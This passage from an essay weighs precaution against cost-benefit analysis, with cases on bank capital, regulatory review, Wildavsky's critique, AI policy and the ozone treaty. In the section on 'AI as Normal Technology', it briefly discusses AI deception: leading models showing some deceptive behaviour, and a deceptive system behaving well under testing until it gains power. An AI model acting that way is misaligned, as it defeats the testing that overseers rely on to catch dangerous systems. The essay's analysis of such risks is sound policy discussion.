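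A government can also use the calculation to reject measures. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same 0.1 points would not be worthwhile for the United States alone, but might be if several countries shared the cost.

Taxpayers would fund nearly all of this package, but a few firms bear the cost of a safety rule. Cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever pays it, so it doesn't settle whether making those firms pay is fair, and neither does maximin.

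### Bank capital

Regulators have already used this method on bank failures, which cost a few large firms a great deal to prevent. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. A bank with more capital is less likely to fail, but bankers say that holding more makes loans more expensive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and regulators, estimated both effects in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010).

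The Committee found that a country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average, which is a 4 to 5 percent chance each year. In the median study, a crisis caused a total loss of 63 percent of a year's output, because economies often never fully return to their old path. Lowering the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point would therefore save an average of about 0.6 percent of output a year. By comparison, the Committee estimated that raising banks' capital by one percentage point of their risk-weighted assets would lower output by about 0.09 percent.

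By the break-even formula, an extra percentage point of capital has to cut the yearly probability of a crisis by only about 0.14 percentage points (0.09 ÷ 63). If crises do no permanent damage, the loss falls to 19 percent of a year's output and the required cut rises to nearly half a percentage point. The extra capital still pays for itself if it prevents about one crisis in ten.

The banks objected mainly to the estimate of cost. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, forecast that the reforms as a whole would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent lower by 2015. To justify a permanent loss of that size, the reforms would have to cut the yearly probability of a crisis by nearly five percentage points, which was roughly the entire risk. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since the banks forecast the effect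 of the entire package over five years and the Committee estimated the lasting effect of each percentage point of capital. Still, the gap shows that even when a danger is common enough for its frequency to be estimated, the result of weighing costs and benefits can depend on who supplies the cost figure.

Some supporters of strict financial rules distrust cost-benefit analysis. In *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies*, a report for the campaign group Better Markets, Hall (2025) calls such analysis of financial regulation unworkable and inaccurate, and accuses the industry of demanding it for decades to slow and weaken rules. A demand for complete figures can be used to delay rules, as can a demand for proof. But the Basel Committee needed only rough figures for its calculation, which favoured the regulators.

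### Several catastrophes at once

Judging each danger separately can lead to the wrong decision even when every estimate is accurate. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) measures the benefit of removing a danger as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to be rid of it, and the cost as the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for removing it. In one of the paper's examples, society would give up 60 percent of consumption to remove a first catastrophe and 20 percent to remove a second. Removing the first costs 20 percent and the second 10 percent. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society should carry out only the first.

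To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck convert these percentages into changes in welfare. If *w* is what society would pay, *τ* is the tax and *η* measures society's aversion to risk, the benefit is *B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1* and the cost is *K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1*. Benefits add and costs multiply, so the best combination has the highest ratio of 1 plus the sum of the *B*s to the product of the (1 + *K*)s. With *η* at 3, the example gives the following results.

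| Catastrophes removed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.0 |
| Second only | 1.56 ÷ 1.23 | 1.3 |
| First only | 6.25 ÷ 1.56 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6.81 ÷ (1.56 × 1.23) | 3.5 |

People value protection from the second catastrophe most when the first might also impoverish them. Once the first has been removed, they would give up only about 4 percent of their consumption to remove the second, but doing so costs 10 percent. An official who considered the second catastrophe alone would estimate the benefit at 20 percent and approve the project.

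Many small dangers can cause the same trouble. Suppose society would give up 2 percent of consumption to remove each danger, and removing each one costs 1.5 percent. If *η* is 2, society should stop after removing about 17, however many remain. If *η* is 4, it should stop after about 6. Sunstein's worry that an agency could bankrupt the country through individually defensible decisions therefore applies to cost-benefit analysis as well as to maximin, though cost-benefit analysis has a known correction.

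The correction hardly matters for most safety rules. Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary test for projects that are small relative to the economy, as long as there aren't too many of them. A $1 billion rule is easily small enough, and so is the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, at $40 billion a year. The correction starts to matter when a government adds up everything it might do about climate change, pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other catastrophes.

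### Guesses and fat tails

The probabilities in such calculations may be little better than guesses. Ord's 10 percent for AI is the product of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe. Neither figure is based on a record of past cases. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and note that machine learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions were reworded slightly.

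Break-even analysis doesn't settle whether to regulate when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which for the five chemical companies was about 1 in 2,000 a year. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in 50,000. A regulator who gives the first estimate a 10 percent chance of being right and the second a 90 percent chance gets an average of about 1 in 1,900, which is just enough to justify the rule. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore be quite precautionary, because one alarming estimate may decide the outcome even when officials think it is probably wrong. This also gives anyone who wants a rule a reason to produce an alarming estimate.

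Averaging experts' estimates treats their disagreement as if it gave known odds, but most people respond differently to known and unknown odds. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes an experiment with two urns, one holding equal numbers of red and blue balls and the other an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to back, which is inconsistent if they are only estimating odds. Farber thinks this reluctance to bet on unknown odds is often sensible outside the laboratory, because when two models of a danger disagree completely, perhaps nobody understands it and the truth lies outside both. Some economic models include this reluctance in the calculation, but they require officials to say how likely each estimate is to be correct. Farber's α-precautionary principle doesn't, because it weighs only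 the best and worst cases, though officials then have to choose α, the relative weight of the two.

A more technical problem is that a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. In Martin and Pindyck's model, each disaster leaves people with a random fraction *z* of their consumption. A smaller *β* means that *z* is close to zero more often, which makes the tail fatter. If *η* is 3, the harm to welfare depends on the average value of 1/*z*², which equals *β/(β − 2)*. When *β* is 4, the average disaster leaves people with 80 percent of their consumption and the formula gives 2. When *β* is 2.1, the average disaster leaves them with 68 percent, which is not drastically worse, but the formula gives 21. When *β* is 2, the result is infinite. Martin and Pindyck exclude such cases to keep the expected loss finite.

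Weitzman, whose result on uncertain tails supports the case for precaution, thought climate policy might face this situation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that society would then, in theory, give up almost everything to reduce the risk, a result he called the "dismal theorem". William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value people place on avoiding ruin must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

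Nordhaus's view describes people better, since they accept minute risks of death to get a slightly better dinner across town. He also accounts for unlikely catastrophes. Farber quotes him comparing carbon emissions to spins of a "planetary roulette wheel" and recommending that society pay a premium to avoid it, though Nordhaus admits that the size of the premium is hard to work out. An analyst can always get a finite answer by capping the possible loss, but then the choice of cap may decide whether the rule passes. Phillips-Robins accepts that officials should be wary of relying on numbers alone when a result depends on a very low probability of a very large loss. He would have agencies publish a full written justification with the figures.

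### A review built to restrain

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews major rules and the cost-benefit analyses behind them. Livermore argues that this arrangement does more to keep catastrophes out of cost-benefit analysis than any flaw in the method does. OIRA examines the figures only after an agency has decided to propose a rule, so it has nothing to examine if the agency proposes none. The courts don't correct this, because judges generally won't strike down a rule on the ground that the agency should have spent its time on something more valuable.

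This would do no harm if agencies regulated everything they could, since OIRA would then only have to stop them from regulating too much. Livermore considers that view of agencies a caricature. They have small budgets, and they respond to lawsuits, congressional hearings and accidents in the news. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that no public regulatory analysis had tried to put a value on preventing bioterrorism or on regulating hostile AI.

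Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA and other agencies would look for measures against catastrophe that pass a cost-benefit test, take public comments and recommend rules, research funding or new laws. OIRA did something similar under George W. Bush, when it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act on neglected risks. John Graham, who wrote the 2026 article with Noe, began that practice. The review would need more staff, which Livermore says OIRA lacks even for its existing work. It would also need a president who wanted proposals for new regulation.

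Recent administrations have disagreed about what cost-benefit analysis should include. The budget office's main guidance, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with a version that, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, set a default discount rate of 2 percent and recommended a global point of view when deciding whose gains and losses to count. LawAI (2023), a legal research group, had asked for more, including coverage of catastrophic and existential risks and guidance on irreversible outcomes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025).

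The reinstated Circular has no separate treatment of catastrophic risk. When scientists cannot give probabilities, an agency may present a range of plausible scenarios, with any information that helps show which is most likely. The old advice to consider waiting for more research applies again, especially when a decision is irreversible or has large upfront costs. Farber complains that the Circular doesn't help agencies construct the scenarios or decide what to do with them. For harms to future generations, it suggests discounting at the usual rates of 3 and 7 percent and discussing the ethics. A $100 billion disaster a century away has a present value of about $14 billion at 2 percent, $5 billion at 3 percent and $115 million at 7 percent.

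More rules now have to pass a cost-benefit test. In February 2025 Trump extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, a change that Graham and Noe say has long had support in both parties. They also expect courts to demand evidence that a rule does more good than harm unless a statute forbids considering cost. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good, and lower courts have since struck down several rules on similar grounds. Graham and Noe both worked at OIRA and welcome the trend. A judge reviewing a rule meant to prevent an unprecedented disaster may therefore want figures that nobody can supply with much confidence.

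The same order that restored the old Circular also weakened the cost-benefit test by requiring agencies to identify at least ten rules to repeal for every new one, and to offset the new rule's cost with savings from the repeals. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this in effect replaces the comparison of benefits and costs with a narrower one of costs and savings. In October 2025 OIRA cut its review of deregulation from 90 days to 28, or to 14 for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) reports that agencies also no longer have to quantify some benefits of deregulation, such as an increase in "private freedom".

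Under these terms, an agency could show that the $1 billion chemical plant rule had benefits of $1.96 billion and still be unable to issue it. Unless the agency obtained a waiver or a statute required the rule, it would first have to find $1 billion of savings in ten other regulations. The lives the rule was expected to save would not count towards those savings.

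## The view that precaution does harm of its own

The US Food and Drug Administration once banned soft-drink bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic it considered carcinogenic, because small amounts leached into the drink. One alternative was glass, but Huber (1983) recounts in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that exploding glass bottles injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic bottles were introduced. The agency had no legal power to compare that danger with the risk from the plastic.

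Critics of precaution see the same mistake in much larger decisions. They argue that safety rules can cause deaths as well as cost money, and that regulators often fail to count those deaths. This argument doesn't require believing that catastrophes are impossible or that companies can be trusted.

### When one danger replaces another

In a risk-risk trade-off, a measure that reduces one danger increases another. Suppose the five chemical companies make a disinfectant for drinking water, and the $1 billion safety rule raises the disinfectant's price so much that some towns use less. The rule prevents ten expected deaths a year from an accident. If the resulting infections kill more than ten people a year, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents, and hardly anyone would trace the deaths from infection to the rule. Some researchers have similarly attributed deaths to the closing of nuclear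 reactors.

A strong precautionary principle gives contradictory instructions here. The Wingspread version calls for precautions against any threat to health. The accident and the infections are both such threats, so the regulator must impose the rule to prevent one and must not impose it to prevent the other. People escape the contradiction by looking at only one of the dangers. In an article for Econlib, an economics website, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the software engineer Adam Wildavsky complain that supporters of the principle assume, when they ought to prove, that the regulation itself does no harm to health.

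Supporters can avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to catastrophes, as Gardiner does. Scattered infections are not a catastrophe, so the regulator would impose the rule. But it would do so even if the infections killed 50 people a year. Counting both dangers makes more sense, and cost-benefit analysis already allows it. Risk-risk trade-offs are therefore a good argument against strong precaution. They are a much weaker argument against regulation in general, because a government that rejects a rule also chooses between two dangers, and some rules reduce dangers other than the ones they target.

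### Trial and error

Wildavsky gave the fullest version of the critics' case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted *anticipation*, which is predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with *resilience*, which is the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. In the chapter "Anticipation Versus Resilience", his example of anticipation is a ban on selling a drug, and his example of resilience is an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

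Anticipation works only if officials know what harm is coming, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of the book, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where officials can both predict a danger and know what to do about it. Defenders of maximin treat Knightian uncertainty as a reason for precaution, but Wildavsky saw it as a reason to doubt that officials would pick the right precaution. A critic of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, used Wildavsky's argument in a commentary for AEI, a Washington think tank, to question whether a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

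Wildavsky thought that people discover safety mostly by trial and error. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), a letter about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. With fewer trials, people learn from fewer mistakes and leave more faults uncorrected. He also argued that guarding against every conceivable danger uses up the resources people need when something unforeseen happens. He would have guarded against only the most likely or worst dangers, and kept a variety of energy sources in case one failed.

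In the book he added a "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks. A market with many firms can survive the loss of one, and the others can learn from the failure. Short points out that this works only if the failures are independent. In a tightly connected system, one part's failure may bring down the rest.

Trial and error also fails if nobody survives the first error. Wildavsky had accepted something close to this ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (The Public Interest, 1978). He and Sanford Weiner wrote there that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". They added that the nightmares that might occur are potentially limitless, so someone still has to decide which to take seriously.

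This concession covers fewer rules than it seems to. A country would survive a chemical accident that killed 10,000 people, and its engineers would learn from it. The better reply to Wildavsky in such a case is that the engineers would learn too slowly. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the average wait for the first one is a thousand years, and only near misses could teach anyone much before then. Trial and error also raises a question of fairness, because the people killed by an error are often not the people who hoped to gain from the trial. Short thinks Wildavsky treats this question lightly.

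### Whether wealth saves lives

Wildavsky also argued that wealth itself makes people safer. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that safety from accident and disease rose with every increase in American wealth between 1870 and 1970, "except possibly at the highest levels". In the Cato Institute's *Wealthier Is Healthier*, he reported the same pattern across countries and across income groups within the United States. The Econlib article quotes Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

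If that is right, an expensive enough rule causes deaths by making people poorer. In the invented case without the disinfectant, the rule costs $1 billion and is expected to save 300 lives over 30 years. It would do more harm than good if every $3.3 million of lost income caused one death. If the yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000, the rule would be expected to save only 30 lives, and one death for every $33 million of lost income would cancel that benefit. The argument is therefore strongest against expensive rules meant to prevent very unlikely accidents.

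*Fallacy 2* (Revesz and Livermore 2017), a chapter of a book on cost-benefit analysis, questions the assumption that wealth causes health. Sick people earn less, and education may make people both richer and healthier, so the health gap between rich and poor overstates how much an extra dollar would improve health. Short credits governments' monitoring of public health with part of the fall in death rates. A $1 billion loss probably causes fewer deaths if it falls mainly on well-off shareholders than if it falls on poor families, and Wildavsky himself was unsure that greater wealth went with better health among the richest people.

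### New dangers and old ones

Huber, a lawyer and engineer, argued that American regulators are systematically harder on new risks than on old ones. They mostly *set standards* for old risks, which means the agency has to start the process and prove that the danger is significant, and the law usually limits what it can make companies spend. New risks are *screened*. A company must first ask permission and prove that its product is safe, and the agency can refuse because it doesn't know whether the product is safe.

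The Supreme Court upheld a cotton dust standard that the regulator itself estimated would leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease, because the industry could not afford a stricter one. But if the tests needed to license a new pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to make only $19 million from it, the manufacturer won't apply, even if the pesticide is safe, and farmers will keep using the old one.

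Huber's explanation is political. Workers, owners and customers will defend a product they already have, but people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market don't know what they lost. Olson's problem therefore also counts against regulation. The losses from banning something new are spread over many people, as the benefits of a safety rule may be, and nobody organises to complain about them. Screening can even help the largest firms, which can spread its cost over more sales. Sceptics similarly argue that companies with substitutes to sell had reasons to support the ozone treaty.

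Huber argues that ignorance about new risks does not justify the double standard, because people also know surprisingly little about many old ones, including asbestos and wood fires. His claim that new products are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace is harder to accept, since leaded petrol was once a new product. Despite his strong rhetoric, he proposed only that a single agency regulate products that substitute for one another, so that it could compare their dangers. This would help with sweeteners or power stations, but an unprecedented technology may have no close substitute.

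Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at free-market think tanks, goes further. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. Thierer thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through means such as the courts and existing law. He worries that basing policy on worst-case scenarios will prevent the best outcomes from ever happening.

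Lawsuits have the advantage, which Huber also noticed, that a court generally acts only once the harm is real. But they do little to deter harm larger than a company could ever pay for, as Wiener's point about underdeterrence implies. Permissionless innovation therefore suits phone apps much better than chemical plants.

### Miracles

A ban can also remove the small chance of a "miracle". Sunstein warned that maximin ignores this chance. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a new technology will be worth $5 trillion has an expected value of $5 billion. If the chance is unknown, that isn't a reason to favour the ban, because the regulator knows as little about the likelihood of a miracle as about that of a catastrophe.

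*Maximax*, the opposite of maximin, means choosing the option whose best case is better than the others'. Sunstein says it makes sense when two options have about equally bad worst cases and one has an immeasurably better best case. For AI, he expects that eliminating the worst cases would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

The obvious reply is that people can often have the gain later but cannot undo an extinction. At a 3 percent discount rate, delaying the $5 billion expected gain by ten years costs about $1.3 billion, while a permanent ban costs the full $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile if researchers use it to find out whether the danger is real.

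However, some people cannot wait for a restriction to be lifted. Huber notes that American regulators often licensed uniquely effective drugs years after other countries had, and patients who died in the meantime did not benefit from the eventual approval. Temporary restrictions may also last, because the people they deprive don't know they are being deprived. And if Wildavsky was right that much knowledge comes only from use, regulators may know little more at the end of a pause than they did at the start.

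### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply many of these arguments to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which had large effects but took decades to have them. They expect AI methods to keep improving, perhaps quickly. But companies have to turn those methods into products, and organisations have to learn to use them, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect people to have time to adapt.

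Narayanan and Kapoor don't think cost-benefit analysis can settle what to do about AI catastrophes, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. No one can be sure, either, that a restriction would reduce the danger rather than increase it.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement made now can show whether one will happen.

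They therefore make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy. They say governments should fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues, who are much more worried about catastrophe, want similar rules for similar reasons.

Their other aim is resilience, which for them includes preparing in advance to limit damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would guard against bioweapons by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not a terrorist uses AI.

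What they oppose is *nonproliferation*, by which they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences to build it, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They expect such restrictions to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and to do damage of their own:

- With fewer companies competing, many products would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for this reason.
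- Defenders would lose tools for finding bugs in their own software, while determined attackers could train their own.
- Only a few companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.
- Governments would neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone leaked a restricted model.

They also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be false.

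This is a strong argument against building policy around one feared scenario. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and a rule against an unlikely catastrophe is meant for outcomes far from the median. Someone could accept their forecast as the most likely one and still want protection in case it is wrong. The objection of principle also applies to a government that permits a dangerous technology, because it exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject.

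They concede that if AI became a superintelligence that people might not control, nonproliferation would be appealing and possibly necessary. They also admit that promoting competition and open models could make such a system harder to control, but they recommend doing so cautiously anyway, while staying ready to change course. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so this policy doesn't clearly pass their own test of doing no harm if its assumptions are false. Better incident reporting and stronger cyber defences easily pass that test.

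Part of the dispute is factual. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses more than it helps attackers exploit them, and accept that their conclusion would change if that balance shifted. They also expect organisations to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them, for example, its owners would soon withdraw it for repair. Such tests can catch systems that fail openly, but a deceptive system might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI. If they are wrong about that, testing on minor tasks will miss deceptive systems, which are the most important ones to catch.

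## Ozone: how much was known when the cost was imposed

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and filled the bubbles in foam. Chemists expected CFCs to destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Supporters of precaution cite this treaty, the Montreal Protocol, as an example of governments acting before they had proof. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can point out that its benefits far exceeded its costs, and some sceptics think it was an expensive answer to a minor problem. Much of the disagreement depends on which date one considers. Scientists were still unsure about a good deal when governments agreed on the first cuts, but they had demonstrated the danger by the time governments agreed to end CFC production altogether.

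### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone. The ozone absorbs more ultraviolet light, breaks apart and forms again. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone in this region, the stratosphere, would make a layer about 3 millimetres thick, but it blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet-B (UV-B) light, which damages DNA and can cause skin cancer.

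Ogden (1988), in *The Montreal Protocol*, explains how CFCs upset this balance:

1. CFCs leak out of spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere.
2. Intense ultraviolet light there splits them and frees their chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and loses its own oxygen to it (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

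The chlorine can then repeat the reaction, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Bromine from halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers, destroys ozone in the same way but more effectively.

The two most common CFCs last for about 64 and 108 years. As long as people release them faster than they break down, the amount in the air keeps rising, even if emissions stay constant. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that emissions would have to fall by about 85 percent just to stop the rise. A government that waited until people were visibly suffering would therefore face decades of damage, whatever it did next.

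### The spray can ban

In June 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* with the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, but nobody had measured any loss. More than half of American production of the two main CFCs then went into spray cans. News reports worried shoppers, and makers of pumps and other sprays advertised that their products contained no CFCs, so sales of spray cans containing CFCs fell before any law restricted them. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences judged the theory broadly valid but hedged on whether to act at once.

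In 1977 Congress told the EPA to propose rules, taking cost into account, for anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger the public. This standard required even less certainty than the phrase "will endanger", which the judges in the *Ethyl* case had already interpreted loosely. In March 1978, the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs in sprays, except for essential uses.

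The American government did act on a theory alone when it imposed this ban. But the ban put little burden on anyone, since substitutes were already on sale and some manufacturers stood to gain. It didn't cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, where giving up CFCs would have been much harder.

Public interest then faded. The Academy published lower estimates of the damage. World CFC use had stayed roughly level since 1974 as people gave up the old spray cans, but now it began to grow again. The forecasts had been steadier. Between 1975 and 1985, researchers using a model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeatedly estimated how much ozone would eventually be lost if emissions of the two main CFCs stayed at their 1974 level. Their estimates averaged 12.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, and none was below about 4 percent.

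### The hole

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The loss reached about half at its worst, and no model had predicted anything like it.

The EPA concluded in its 1987 risk assessment that there was too little data to tell whether chlorine and bromine had caused the Antarctic ozone hole or whether the cause was something else, such as air movement or changes in the sun. It added that even if industrial chemicals were responsible, conditions over Antarctica were so unusual that the same thing might not happen elsewhere. Yet people often remember the hole as the proof that led to the treaty. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified American documents, describes the 1985 paper as finding that CFCs were to blame.

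Evidence from the rest of the world was no clearer. Ground measurements had shown no statistically significant change in total ozone between 1970 and 1983. Early satellite data suggested a global fall of 4 to 6 percent, but a scientific panel later found that the satellite instrument had drifted, and the panel could not confirm so large a loss.

By the 1987 negotiations, the theory that CFCs destroy ozone had survived thirteen years of research, and models predicted severe ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. Scientists had also found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not agreed on its cause. Nobody had confirmed a global loss of ozone or shown that such a loss had harmed anyone.

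### The memo of 15 May 1987

That spring Thomas Moore, one of President Reagan's economic advisers, wrote to the director of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, whose staff were preparing a background paper on ozone. Moore wanted the paper to include a paragraph on costs and benefits. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) considered a first step in which countries would freeze their CFC use and cut it by 20 percent, and a second step in which they would cut it by another 30 percent.

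Moore took his figures for deaths from the EPA's risk assessment, which covered Americans then alive and those born through 2075. The EPA estimated that the freeze and the first cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer. Moore valued this at $1,328 billion, after discounting, and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times the cost. The further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. He gave no cost for that cut but thought it also looked justified, with a much smaller ratio of benefits to cost.

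Moore said only that he had used "standard assumptions" to value lives and discount the future. Dividing his estimate of the benefits by his estimate of the deaths prevented shows that he valued preventing each death at about $1.3 million in present value. At that value, preventing about 9,700 deaths, or 1 percent of the number he expected, would have covered the $13 billion cost. An official could therefore have given the EPA's forecast a 1-in-100 chance of being right, assumed that nobody would die if it was wrong, and still have found that the first step broke even.

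Moore called his result a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all effects unrelated to health. But he also assumed that people would not change their behaviour as the sun grew more dangerous, for example by wearing hats or staying in the shade, and this raises his estimate. People would certainly have protected themselves to some extent, though giving up time outdoors would also have been a loss.

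The benefit estimate also includes everyone born through 2075, and many of the people saved had not been born in 1987. A government that counted only its living citizens, as Shulman and Thornley do, would estimate a smaller benefit.

The cost estimates were even rougher. Industry had put the cost of a freeze at about $1 billion by 2000, and the EPA's higher estimate for a 30 percent cut was about $4 billion over the same period. Moore did not explain how he got from these figures to $13 billion. But even if the true cost had been ten times his figure, it would have been a tenth of the benefits.

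### How Reagan decided

The State Department and the EPA wanted both steps. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group of officials who doubted the science and opposed the second step. The departments of Commerce and Agriculture and the White House budget office supported him. In February Paul Gigot, who was working for the Domestic Policy Council, had asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze. The State Department and the EPA argued that a treaty that stopped at 20 percent might be worse than none, because people would think the problem was solved.

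Moore's figures helped the State Department partly because they came from the Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical of regulating CFCs. Nobody could easily dismiss its conclusion as the work of environmentalists. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the analysis a "major break" in the dispute.

The argument continued, and a meeting on 20 May didn't settle it. Secretary of State George Shultz then pressed for a decision from the president, while Attorney General Edwin Meese wanted more discussion. Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported, including the second cut.

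It is hard to know how much the memo influenced him. The National Security Archive thinks it must have played a major role, but calls what happened in those six days something of a mystery. Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz, who intervened behind the scenes. Officials also expected that without a treaty the courts would make the EPA restrict American companies alone, so even people who cared mainly about industry had a reason to want one. The 100-to-1 ratio applied only to the first step, while the main fight over the treaty's terms was about the second, for which Moore had no ratio.

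### The treaty and the proof that followed

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level in 1989, cut it by 20 percent in 1993 and halve it in 1998. They also had to freeze their halon use from about 1992. Developing countries got ten more years. Members could not trade freely in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

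Someone following maximin would not have written this treaty, because its 50 percent cut was well short of the 85 percent needed to stop CFCs from accumulating. The members promised to review the evidence periodically and revise the limits, so they could tighten them if the danger proved real and loosen them if it did not. These reviews allowed for the learning that Wildavsky complained precaution rules out.

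On 14 March 1988, the US Senate approved the treaty, which committed the United States to halving its CFC use. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had declined worldwide by more than the models predicted, and clearly linked CFCs to the Antarctic hole. Ogden reports that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere fell by between 1.7 and 3 percent from 1969 to 1986.

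After that the members tightened the limits quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the end of 1995. Much of the cost of giving up CFCs therefore came from decisions made after scientists had shown what caused the hole.

Better evidence did not prevent mistakes. *Doomsday Déjà Vu* (Lieberman 1998), a critical report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how NASA warned at a press conference in February 1992 that an ozone hole was likely to open over the Arctic. Within days the Senate had voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out and President Bush had agreed to one, but the hole never appeared.

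### The EPA's figures

In August 1988 the EPA published a much longer analysis to accompany the American rules to carry out the treaty. It valued each death prevented at $3 million, a figure that rose with incomes, and discounted future amounts at 2 percent a year. The table compares its results with Moore's.

| | Memo, May 1987: freeze and 20% cut | EPA, August 1988: freeze and 20% cut | EPA, August 1988: full Montreal terms |
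|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths prevented | 992,900 | 3.49 million | 3.65 million |
| Benefits | $1,328 billion | $3,396 billion | $3,575 billion |
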